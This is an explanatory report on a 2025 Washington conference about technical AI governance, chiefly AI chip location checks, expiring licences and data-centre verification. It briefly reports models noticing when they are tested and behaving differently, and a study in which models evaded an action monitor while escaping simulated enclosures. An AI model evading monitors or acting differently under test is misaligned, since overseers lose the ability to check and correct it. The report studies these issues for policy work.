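# The Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference in Washington, 2025

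## Who organised the conference and how it was run

The Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference (TIAP) took place in Washington, D.C., on 31 May and 1 June 2025. Engineers, researchers and policymakers discussed technical tools for governing artificial intelligence, mainly ways to find out where AI chips are and what their owners do with them. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, organised the event with RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). FAR.AI held a second conference with the same partners in March 2026, which its staff described in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026).

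Almost all public information about the 2025 event comes from FAR.AI, which has published an event page, a press release, a recap and transcripts of recorded talks. There is little independent confirmation, partly because of FAR.AI's confidentiality rules for the event.

### The organisers and their money

FAR.AI began work in July 2022. By the end of 2023, according to its round-up *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it had twelve full-time staff, thirteen academic papers and a coworking space with forty members. Its researchers mostly study how AI systems fail. Adam Gleave, the co-founder and chief executive, reported in the newsletter *FAR.AI 2025 Q2* (2025) that in the spring of 2025 they were attacking the layered safeguards that AI companies put around their models, and testing whether training a model with a lie detector makes it more honest or just better at lying. On its current website,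 under the heading *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, the organisation lists "convening decision makers" among the ways it gets its research into use. The conference was therefore part of FAR.AI's normal work, and its write-ups of the event also serve to promote it.

FAR.AI paid for the conference from its general funds and from contributions by two donors, Nevin Freeman and Brandon Goldman, whom it thanks on the event page, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025). The page doesn't give the amounts or the donors' affiliations. Freeman is probably the co-founder of the digital-currency company Reserve whom CoinDesk's profile *Nevin Freeman* describes as concerned about the long-term risks of AI. Goldman is probably the partner at the investment firm Lionheart Ventures who wrote, in the Foresight Institute's profile *Brandon Goldman*, that he was concentrating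 on AI safety. FAR.AI's principal supporters for 2025 included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Helen Toner, who works at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, gave a keynote. No public source links any of these supporters' grants to the conference.

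How the four organisations divided the work is also unknown, but the speaker list gives some idea of what each partner brought. RAND, a large research organisation with long experience of defence questions, supplied Kevin Wei, Chris Byrd and Lennart Heim, who studies AI chips and opened the second day. FAI, a think tank on the political right, supplied its chief economist, Samuel Hammond. In its *Quarterly Update Q3 2025* (2025), FAI recommended a magazine profile headlined "Meet the Rave-Throwing Think Tank Shaping the Tech Right". FAR.AI called the conference nonpartisan, and a right-leaning partner presumably helped in Washington when Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress.

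No one spoke for CNAS, a national security think tank, though Tim Fist, who appeared for the Institute for Progress, was also an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, according to its *AI Action Plan* (2025). CNAS's clearest contribution to the talks was a white paper on chip smuggling, which Gleave cited on stage. The partners may have played a fairly small part in running the event. FAI's letter to supporters for that quarter, *Quarterly Update Q2 2025* (2025), describes its events in detail, including a reception before New York's Tech Week, and does not mention the conference, though an omission from a newsletter is weak evidence.

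FAR.AI aimed the event at "researchers or engineers with relevant expertise", especially in hardware, and at policymakers who wanted to learn more. It hoped to inspire technical professionals, build networks in the field and prompt work on its most pressing problems, but set no target for legislation.

### What "technical AI governance" means

Most of the speakers assumed that their audience knew certain terms. *Compute* is the computing power that developers need to train and run AI systems, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks* (2025), Heim recalled that his policy work started when he plotted the compute used to train AI systems and saw that it was doubling every six months. *Export controls* here are the US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to certain countries, especially China. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models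 of its time.

In his talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (2025), Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford defined technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Such work can help governments see when they need to act, for instance by tracking trends in AI development. It can also inform their decisions and help officials carry them out. For example, a chip that reported its own location would help officials enforce export controls.

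Bucknall took the definition from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey that he and Anka Reuel led. More than thirty experts worked on it, according to a summary that the think tank interface published under the same title. The survey arranges unsolved technical problems on a grid. One side lists what someone might want to govern: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment, the stage at which people use a system. The other lists abilities that a decision-maker might want, such as assessing a system, getting access to it, verifying its developer's claims about it, or securing it. The cell for verification and compute, for example, includes the problems of checking where a chip is and what computations it has run.

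Bucknall then used the lack of information about AI to show how a complaint about policy can turn into research questions. Officials need to know what AI systems can do, and where and how companies build them, even if they decide not to regulate. People outside the companies can see little of this. He cited the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores developers on what they disclose. The average score was 89% for capabilities, 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce those risks, and 15% for effects on the world. He acknowledged that the last score may be low partly because developers don't know the effects themselves, since nobody has a good way to measure them. If so, requiring disclosure would not be enough, because developers would have little information to disclose.

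To fill the gap, Bucknall said, one would need tests of AI systems, independent oversight, monitoring of the industry as a whole and reports of incidents. He took the tests apart further:

- A test has to be valid, which means that it measures the thing it is supposed to measure.
- It has to be affordable, and good benchmarks take a lot of labour and compute.
- Other people have to be able to repeat it, although results shift with the version of the model and with the hardware and software underneath.
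- Its results should be statistically significant, which takes many runs and pushes the cost up again.

Independent oversight fails in a similar way. Outside testers need expertise, access to models and data that does not compromise the security of either, and a way to confirm that they are testing the model they think they are. Incident reporting is limited because existing schemes, including one at the OECD, mostly collect incidents that are already public. A confidential scheme would have to decide what to collect and how to protect it.

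This breakdown is useful because engineers can work on most of its items. But outside testers can't use a secure method of access until a developer agrees to grant access or a law requires it to, and that part of the problem is still up to lawmakers.

Bucknall wanted engineers and policymakers to inform each other's work. His example was compute thresholds, rules that apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of compute. Engineers can propose several ways of counting compute, and policymakers may then find that one covers far more models than they intended and ask the engineers to raise the threshold. To show what happens without such exchanges, he cited watermarking, the practice of embedding a machine-readable mark in AI output to make it identifiable. He said policymakers had embraced it a couple of years earlier, while it was still uncertain whether any scheme could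 withstand deliberate attempts to remove the mark, which in text may be removable just by rewording.

The field was small but no longer obscure. Heim recalled that it had been a niche four or five years earlier. Seven weeks after the conference, Bucknall, Lisa Soder and colleagues ran a full-day *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025) at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### Gleave's case for better tools

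In *Day 1 Opening Remarks* (2025), Gleave set out the argument behind the conference. He described a debate stuck between innovation, meaning rapid technical progress, and safety, which people picture as "onerous, really expensive regulation". He blamed the deadlock on a lack of good technical mechanisms, which he said left policymakers to choose between two bad options. New mechanisms, he argued, would let them have both progress and trustworthy systems.

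Gleave offered two precedents. The first was air pollution, which had caused problems such as acid rain for more than a century. Banning coal plants would have seriously damaged the economy, and doing nothing harmed public health. He said standardised measurement "changed everything". Hundreds of American power plants now have instruments that measure their emissions continuously, and each plant has an emissions cap that it can trade with others. Operators can idle the plant outside peak hours, fit filters or buy permits from another utility, whichever is cheapest.

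This history supports only part of the argument. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, Congress created the trading system for sulphur dioxide, a main cause of acid rain, set the national cap and required plants to install continuous monitors. Regulators could not have enforced the cap without measurements, so Gleave was right that a tool made a cheaper policy workable. But the monitors did not determine how much pollution to allow, and operators installed them because the law required it.

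His second precedent was differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing anyone in it, by adding random noise to the results. In the standard definition, including or leaving out any one person's record can change the probability of any given result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where ε is a number the publisher chooses. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but noisier statistics. The US Census Bureau, Apple and Google all use the method, and Gleave said that it had solved what looked like an intractable conflict between privacy and useful data. It would be more accurate to say that it made the trade-off measurable, because someone still has to choose ε and no theorem determines which value is fair.

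Gleave conceded that not every problem has a clean technical solution. His most developed AI example was testing whether frontier models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Much of the relevant expertise is classified and held in national laboratories, and the experts often cannot test a model because they would have to send secret material over the public internet. He proposed that a trusted third party run the model in a secure environment, which would protect both the secret test questions and the developer's model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). He said that several cloud providers already held the necessary certifications, and he called the problem "very solvable". But if certified facilities already existed, the main thing missing was an agreement between laboratories and developers. His other example, chips that report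 their location or restrict their own use, depended much more on unfinished engineering.

Gleave's argument holds in a weaker form. A good tool can make a policy cheaper, and sometimes makes an otherwise unthinkable policy possible, but somebody still has to decide how strict the policy should be. Heim, who likes to say that trusting the maths is sometimes better than trusting people, similarly cautioned the next morning that whether an AI system is good "is not a technical property".

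### Programme and attendance

FAR.AI listed six keynote speakers in its press release, also titled *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025). Bill Foster, a member of Congress, and Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, held elected office. The others were Toner, Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The programme also included other main talks, such as Bucknall's, and three batches of short "lightning talks". These sixteen talks covered subjects from hydropower to the cryptographic protection of chips. Heim's highlight of the first day was a demonstration session, with people "walking in here with GPUs", the processors that do most AI computation. He thought it was rare to have hardware engineers in Washington.

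The agenda also included a lot of time for networking. Gleave urged people to approach strangers, and joked that a suit or a T-shirt would show which side someone was on. In *Troubling translation* (2025), Meyer examined two other American efforts to connect researchers with policymakers, including the consortium around the US AI Safety Institute, and concluded that such work requires building relationships, not just communicating more simply. If that holds here too, the networking, which left no record, may have been the most useful part of the conference.

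FAR.AI put attendance at over 150. Heim guessed "200, 300" from the stage. Both could be right, since FAR.AI gave only a minimum, but its figure is the safer one to use.

The conference took place on Saturday 31 May and Sunday 1 June 2025. The text of FAR.AI's event page gives these dates, which fit the calendar, the press release and Gleave's newsletter. The pages for individual talks are dated 30 and 31 May, each a day early. FAR.AI's July 2025 recap, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025), mistakenly places the conference "in April".

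### Confidentiality and the surviving record

Participants attended under the Chatham House Rule, so they could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it, who else was there or where any of those people worked. The default for journalists was stricter, and everything at the venue and on the event's online platforms was off the record. However, speakers in the main hall could choose to go on the record and be recorded for public release, and conversations in a separate press room were on the record unless someone asked otherwise. Journalists could not get a waiver anywhere else, whereas participants could waive the Chatham House Rule for any conversation if everyone in it agreed. Speakers' names were public, but the list of attendees was not. Only registered press and the organisers could write about the event for news outlets.

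Off-the-record meetings are common in Washington, and FAR.AI said it held this one off the record to encourage candour. This makes the event considerably harder to study afterwards, because the public record consists of talks that the speakers agreed to release and that FAR.AI said it was "selectively greenlighting". The record contains proposals but very little of the reaction to them. For example, Bucknall finished with about seven minutes left for questions, but the published transcript stops before the first one.

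The list of talks also has gaps. FAR.AI names 24 speakers on the event page and links to 27 recorded sessions. Ten people in the recordings are not among the named speakers, so at least 34 people were on the programme. Seven of the named speakers have no recording there: Khan, Hammond, Fist, Byrd, Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, Jenny Marron of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Abigail Hoskin of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. FAR.AI does not explain why. They may have declined to go on the record, or spoken in sessions that nobody recorded. Since Hammond has no recording and no named speaker is from CNAS, RAND is the only partner whose staff appear in the recordings. Khan's missing recording matters too, because he gave a keynote and was an adviser to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which is closely concerned with chip exports.

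No journalist or ordinary attendee seems to have published an account of the two-day conference. The closest thing to one from outside FAR.AI is an essay by Toner on unresolved debates about the future of AI, based on her talk there and published in her newsletter *Rising Tide* on 30 June 2025.

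## Proposals to locate, license and verify AI chips

Gleave said in his opening remarks that export controls on AI chips "run on paperwork and trust". A buyer in a third country can pass chips to a shell company, which sends them on to China. Most of the hardware proposals at the conference aimed to replace some of that trust with technical checks. Several speakers hoped to use the same tools later for the harder job of checking what companies and rival states do with their chips.

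### The scale of smuggling

Gleave, citing a forthcoming CNAS paper, said that smugglers had taken over 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, worth about $2.5 billion, into China in the previous twelve months. CNAS published its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), ten days after the conference. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Gleave's figure was near the median, but he presented it as a minimum, and the report's low estimate is a tenth as large.

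The range is wide because the researchers had to extrapolate from a few known cases. Tim Fist, who spoke at the conference, and Erich Grunewald simulated two smuggling routes many times with different guesses about their size. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk and send some of the chips to China. The CNAS researchers also found 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The offers implied a stock of around 100,000 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used to train AI models, but the researchers warned that the sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

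*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a later estimate of the same order. It puts the number at 169,000 chips for 2024, with a 90% interval of 66,000 to 440,000, and at 280,000 for 2025. Epoch AI borrowed part of its model from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but it also drew on newer indictments and press investigations. It calculated that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total. Its largest unknown was the share of smuggling that is discovered, which it assumed was between 10% and 80%. CNAS recommended location verification partly because it would supply this information.

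### Foster's location check

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a physicist, gave the most detailed of the hardware proposals in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025). He described a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia inspected and found in order, then found empty a week or two later. Smugglers may also fool inspectors during the visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly shipped servers to China, then filled a site with dummies carrying copied labels and serial numbers.

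Foster's check would catch a dummy, because a dummy cannot sign anything. It works as follows:

1. The data centre connects a trusted device, which Foster called a sentinel, to the network that links its chips. The sentinel's own position is known.
2. The sentinel sends a chip a challenge, in practice a fresh random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key embedded in it and sends the signature back.
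4. The sentinel checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and the time the reply took, which limits how far away the chip can be.

The limit comes from the speed of light, *c*, about 300,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after a time *t*, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip is at most *ct*/2 away. Foster set *t* at 10 microseconds. Light travels about 3 km in that time, so the chip must be within 1.5 km, or 0.93 mile. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 1 km, and any time the chip spends on signing lowers it further. A sentinel could check 100,000 chips, at 10 microseconds each, in about one second.

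The signing also has to fit into those 10 microseconds. Foster said that data could leave a chip in less than a microsecond, but he gave no time for the signature. If the whole exchange took a millisecond, the chip could be up to 150 km away. That would be precise enough to tell whether a chip was in Singapore or China, but not which of two neighbouring buildings it was in.

Foster suggested using a managed iPhone as the sentinel, locked against tampering and plugged into the data centre's network, with satellites confirming its position. If that position is wrong, the locations of all the chips it verifies will be wrong too. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warned that someone can fake GPS signals for about $200 and that reception inside a data centre may be poor. Foster mentioned the emergency satellite link in modern phones,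 which may be harder to deceive than GPS alone, but he didn't work out how it would resist an owner determined to cheat.

The IAPS design uses servers at known places, often far from the chip, instead of a trusted device in every building. The servers time the chip's replies to narrow its position to within 10 to 1,000 km. Over such distances the result depends partly on assumptions about network speed, and an owner with unusually fast private lines could make a chip look closer than it is. The system is cheap by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would cost under $1 million and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

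Both designs identify a chip by its key, so a smuggler who extracted the key could move the chip and leave a decoy behind to answer the challenges. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

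Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than a signal takes to travel between places on Earth, so the checker has to know very precisely how long an honest run takes. If a cheat could make the program 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved could hide a move of about 2,900 km over fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk in general terms, but they have yet to show that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, warm up or travel. Twenty-four chips are also very few compared with the 100,000 that a single data centre may hold.

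Timing checks cannot find a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that these checks therefore miss diversion during shipping and storage, before a chip is installed. The checks also require a record of which chips should respond, which is why Foster wanted manufacturers and distributors to keep a database of chip locations and report any discrepancy. If a listed chip did not respond, that would be grounds for an inspection but would not prove theft.

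The basic method is nonetheless practical. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own. Foster later said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could build what he wanted (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible*, 2026). In December 2026 Nvidia said it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

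The hardware demonstrations that Heim praised may also have included location checks. FAR.AI does not name the demonstrators on its event page or in its recap, but the recap mentions "chip-tracking devices" among the innovations discussed.

### Licences that expire

Finding a smuggled chip does not prevent its use, so Foster wanted chips that stop working unless someone renews their permission to run. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsored, would require location checks but only a study of such licensing.

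Each time such a chip powers on, it checks for a valid licence and does not start without one. To tell whether the licence has expired, it needs a clock that its owner can't set back. Foster said that Nvidia's modules already contain a trusted timer, so a chip would not need a permanent internet connection. The owner could fetch a new licence every six months, and the chip would check it against the timer.

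As Foster described it, the firmware checks the licence only at start-up. A smuggled chip could work for the rest of its six-month licence. Unless the firmware also checked while running, the chip might keep working after the licence expired, until someone restarted it. Shorter licences would reduce the time a smuggled chip could run, but they would also make it more likely that a late renewal shut down an honest customer's chips.

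The licence is also useless if the owner can start the chip without the check. Preventing that takes secure boot, a start-up sequence that accepts only software with the manufacturer's signature. Foster was unsure whether a debugging mode can bypass secure boot, because Nvidia's public documents, he said, "sort of go both ways", but he insisted that no exported chip should have such a mode. He thought a firmware change would probably be enough. That may be optimistic, because the chip also needs rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware with known holes. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this protection is probably not secure enough in H100s. If so, the licence might work only on new chips, and not on the hundreds of thousands already smuggled.

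Governments could ask what a company was doing with its chips each time its licence came up for renewal. Foster gave the example of Elon Musk deciding he no longer had to file reports, and the issue coming up when his licence ran out. But whoever issued the licences would have great power, and Foster said the rest of the free world would not accept an American president deciding alone. He counted six or eight countries that control essential steps in chip production, and proposed splitting the licensing key among six of them so that any four could issue a licence.

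Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to split a secret key so that only a large enough group of holders can recover it. In Adi Shamir's method, the key is the number *s* in a cubic formula, *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*² + *cx*³, in which the other coefficients are random. Each of six countries receives one point on the curve, from *f*(1) to *f*(6). Any four points are enough to calculate *s*, but three give no information about it in the finite arithmetic the method uses. Rebuilding the key in one place would give thieves a new target, so a practical system would probably let each country produce part of a signature without ever assembling the key.

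Because a licence needs the approval of only four of the six members, the system still works if any two are lost. Foster had in mind a government that the others stopped trusting, or Taiwan after an invasion. But any three countries can also block a licence, and any four can grant one over the objections of the other two, even if one of those two is the United States. Congress seems unlikely to agree to that soon. The split also leaves out the manufacturer, which could in principle use its own firmware-signing key to authorise an update that bypasses licences.

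In the long term, Foster wanted to give international AI safety conferences something concrete to negotiate, namely the conditions for a licence. The scheme's mathematics can't determine those conditions, and he did not specify them.

Sara McNaughton spoke in *AI National Security Policy* (2025) about the companies that would have to comply with such rules. She had helped write the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which governed exports of advanced chips around the world, and now advised technology companies at Beacon Global Strategies. She argued that officials should put practical rules ahead of ideal ones and use what companies know about compliance. She worried most that the Trump administration would replace the diffusion rule with separate, probably confidential agreements between governments, which would leave companies unable to plan. She also repeated a remark from Saif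 Khan's unpublished keynote that a policymaker, like a judge, should hear every side and then decide.

### Proving what a data centre is running

A chip in the right place with a valid licence can still run something dangerous or forbidden. Onni Aarne of IAPS addressed this in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025). He started from attestation, in which a chip typically computes a digital fingerprint of its software and signs it with a built-in key. An outsider can then confirm that the chip is genuine and has the latest security updates. Confidential computing builds on this by running code in a protected part of the chip and proving to outsiders which code is there.

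These tools are a patchwork, each covering a single device. Aarne wanted to extend them to a whole data centre, from processors to network chips, and to add tamper-evident cameras and verifiable records of who enters. The physical measures matter because a signed statement from one chip cannot show whether there is an undeclared chip in the next room. An operator could then show a regulator that it was continuously meeting its security obligations, and prove something about a model's general design without revealing its weights.

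Aarne said that this needs more research, but that much of the technology exists and lacks a standard. He argued that governments cannot require "verifiability", or sign a treaty about it, until someone defines exactly what counts. He is right about treaties, where each side will look for loopholes, but the point is weaker for domestic law, since Congress can require a result and leave the technique open, as the Chip Security Act does for location checks. A standard would also not remove the need to trust the chip's maker, as FAR.AI acknowledges on its page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*.

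Tina Morrison of EQTY Lab presented a commercial product along these lines in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (2025). In her seventeen years in the federal government, she had seen healthcare companies submit test results as screenshots pasted into PDFs. Her company's software, which she said Nvidia and Intel were building into their next chips, issues certificates that record which data and code an AI process used, where it ran and who ran it. In a medical-imaging demonstration, an auditor could check the results without seeing the model or rerunning the work, and the software added 10% to the computing required. That figure comes from the vendor, and a certificate can show that a test took place but not whether the test was a good one.

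Morrison called the certificates tamper-proof. Fatemeh Ganji of Worcester Polytechnic Institute was more cautious about hardware in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* (2025). She explained that attackers can learn secrets by physically observing a chip or disturbing its operation, sometimes even when it computes on encrypted data. The right cryptography can stop some of these attacks, with overhead she considered acceptable. Her team is also designing a way for an AI chip to prove to a separate secure processor that it ran the promised computation, such as sorting pictures of cats and dogs, without leaking the user's data. She had no demonstration yet. The work is part of a wider effort on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would attach a secure processor to each AI chip to enforce whatever rules the parties agree on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees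 Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out the technical options. If this worked, location would matter much less, because the rules would hold wherever the chip was.

These proposals assume that no one steals the models' weights. A thief could run them on unmonitored chips and strip out the safety training. In *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart of the Institute for Security and Technology, who co-leads a task force of about forty people on the problem, used RAND's five security levels. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, and level 5 should withstand a state that has made the company a priority target. She informally estimated that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3. She thought they needed to reach level 5 within one to two years, by radically simplifying their systems and treating AI models as possible insider threats. She also feared sabotage, which would remain a danger even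 if China caught up and no longer needed to steal models.

### Checking on a rival

Heim wanted verification at home and abroad. He said of AI companies, "Right now we just kind of trust them", which he thought might be acceptable for now but not in the long run. On verification between countries, he pointed to Cold War arms agreements, which depended on each side being able to check the other.

In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explained why verification between rivals differs from verification in computer science. Computer scientists usually control the system they are verifying and can examine it as they like. Between rivals, the party under suspicion controls the system and chooses what to reveal, and the other side has to decide whether to believe it. With confidential computing, for example, a company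 checking its own rented servers may be content to trust Nvidia, but a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust an American chipmaker's signature.

Trager also argued that safety research may do less good than people expect if rivals can't verify each other. Developers trade safety against performance, for instance when they decide how long to test a model before release. A new technique that makes models safer at every level of performance also lets a developer raise performance at the same risk. In an invented example, two rival developers each have 10 points to divide between performance and safety, and a new technique raises the total to 12.

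| | Performance | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new technique | 6 | 4 |
| Both spend the gain on safety | 6 | 6 |
| Both spend the gain on performance | 8 | 4 |

Suppose both developers would prefer the middle row. A developer that chose it alone would score 6 for performance against its rival's 8 and might lose the race. If neither can see the other's choice, both may choose the row that scores 8, with no gain in safety. Verification would let each agree to the middle row on condition that the other did too. It would have to be quick, because a developer that learned of cheating a year late would already have lost its position.

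Trager showed that developers could behave this way but offered no data on how often they do. They might keep part of the gain as safety, particularly if accidents drive customers away. Users also get some value from the performance gained in the bottom row.

His institute's own assessment, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), appeared a month after the conference. It concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would place simple, single-purpose checking hardware in data centres and analyse the results, without exposing secrets, in a separate facility that both sides had inspected. The assessment saw much less prospect of verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Even for data centres, engineers still have to settle the details. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust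 AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres. Cankaya published it as a working draft so that specialists would point out his mistakes.

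## Talks on AI progress, testing and national security

Governments will need ways to track and check AI chips sooner if AI advances faster, but the speakers disagreed about how fast it will advance. One wanted emergency measures within three years, while another thought that laws written for railways would be enough. Several others wanted better tests of AI systems, which could help resolve the disagreement.

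### Toner's three questions

In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), Helen Toner tried to explain why news about AI is so contradictory. On one day in 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was struggling to get better results from larger models, and OpenAI announced o3, which the well-known sceptic François Chollet called a significant breakthrough. Toner thought it more productive to ask three narrower questions than to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, would arrive.

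She first asked how far the current approach could go, comparing AI research to a tree and asking whether the branch of GPT-style models would keep bearing fruit or researchers would have to climb back down. In its favour, she said that the progress of the past 10 to 15 years had come from many small and medium-sized improvements, with no need for a great breakthrough. Researchers also had new things to scale up, such as training models to reason in steps. Against it, models still made things up and rarely said "I don't know" when they should. They also had no good way to gain experience on a job over several months. The gains from pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to imitate text, were slowing just as the next step up began to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

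People on both sides cite the same chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long people take to complete a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which each AI system succeeds half the time. That length had been doubling every seven months. At this rate, it would grow from one hour to a working month, about 167 hours, after 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years. This fits the forecast Toner mentioned, that AI systems would be able to do month-long tasks by 2030.

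Sceptics reply that a 50% success rate is of little practical use. If each success were independent, an agent would complete three such tasks in a row one time in eight. The tasks also cover only software and reasoning, and METR has to remove the context that surrounds real work. Ord adds in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the chart doesn't show what the work costs.

Progress since the conference has supported those who expected the approach to go far. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Reliability has improved less. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Google researchers, tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered at least 96% correctly on a single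 try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant.

Toner's second question was how much AI can improve AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Toner pointed to early signs of such a loop. Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search for better algorithms, had cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%. A cut of that size saves millions of dollars on a large training run, but halving the time would take about 69 of them in succession. In an informal survey by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, junior AI researchers and engineers estimated that AI made them 10% to 150% more productive, while senior ones estimated 2% to 30%. The lead engineer of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said that Claude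 had written about 80% of the tool's code.

That last figure is weak evidence of how fast research goes, because someone still has to check the code, decide which experiments are worth running and wait for the results. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding could only double the speed. Toner listed several such bottlenecks but was not sure that any of them would resist automation.

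In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, that AI agents had reduced ten measurable faults in small models, using methods that worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Judgement has been harder to automate. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between pairs of safety proposals, and the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nonetheless predicted in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development.

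Finally, Toner asked whether AI will remain a tool. If it does, the important questions are who uses it and for what, and nobody needs to worry much about what the AI itself is aiming at. She called this a very reasonable starting point, because almost all AI then worked that way. But she gave three reasons why it might change:

- Developers "grow" AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the result works, and they don't understand the parts as a phone maker does.
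- Some models had begun to notice when someone was testing them, which defeats the purpose of a test if they then behave differently.
- Companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that carry out long, complicated tasks with little supervision.

The first reason is weak by itself, since people used yeast and oxen for thousands of years without understanding how they worked. The commercial one is stronger, because it gives companies an incentive to hand over control even if they would rather keep it. Toner also suggested a middle position, in which AI resembles a market or a bureaucracy. These have no minds, but they keep running when someone stops using them, and it makes sense to ask what each is optimising for.

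Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind spoke at the conference about keeping AI agents under control inside the companies that develop them, according to FAR.AI's recap, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025*. How to do this is still an open question, and AI has since become harder to supervise. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. The models were following instructions, so the result is evidence of ability, not of a wish to escape.

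### A thousand days or ordinary policy

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, was certain that AGI was an emergency. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), he said that the United States had perhaps "three years—or 1,000 days" to get ready. A thousand days from the conference is late February 2028. FAR.AI publicised the figure as a theme of the whole event, but it comes from Beall's talk.

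He grouped his proposals under three verbs:

- Protect: tighten export controls, stop Chinese researchers from using restricted chips through American cloud services, limit the public release of powerful models, prepare for attacks on AI projects, and fund research into controlling AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project.
- Promote: bring AI into the armed forces much faster, build more power plants and data centres, and sell American AI to allies.
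- Prepare: require AI companies to be far more open with the government, run classified tests for dangerous abilities, negotiate an AGI treaty with China, and plan for nationalisation in case AGI threatens the constitutional order.

Beall did not explain how he arrived at 1,000 days. He relied on public warnings from the heads of AI companies and on the claim that nobody yet knows how to build a very advanced system that people can reliably steer. Researchers widely accept that claim, but the warnings are weaker evidence about timing because the same executives benefit when investors believe AGI is close. Still, the AI Futures Project used a more explicit method, and its 2027 forecast falls within Beall's window.

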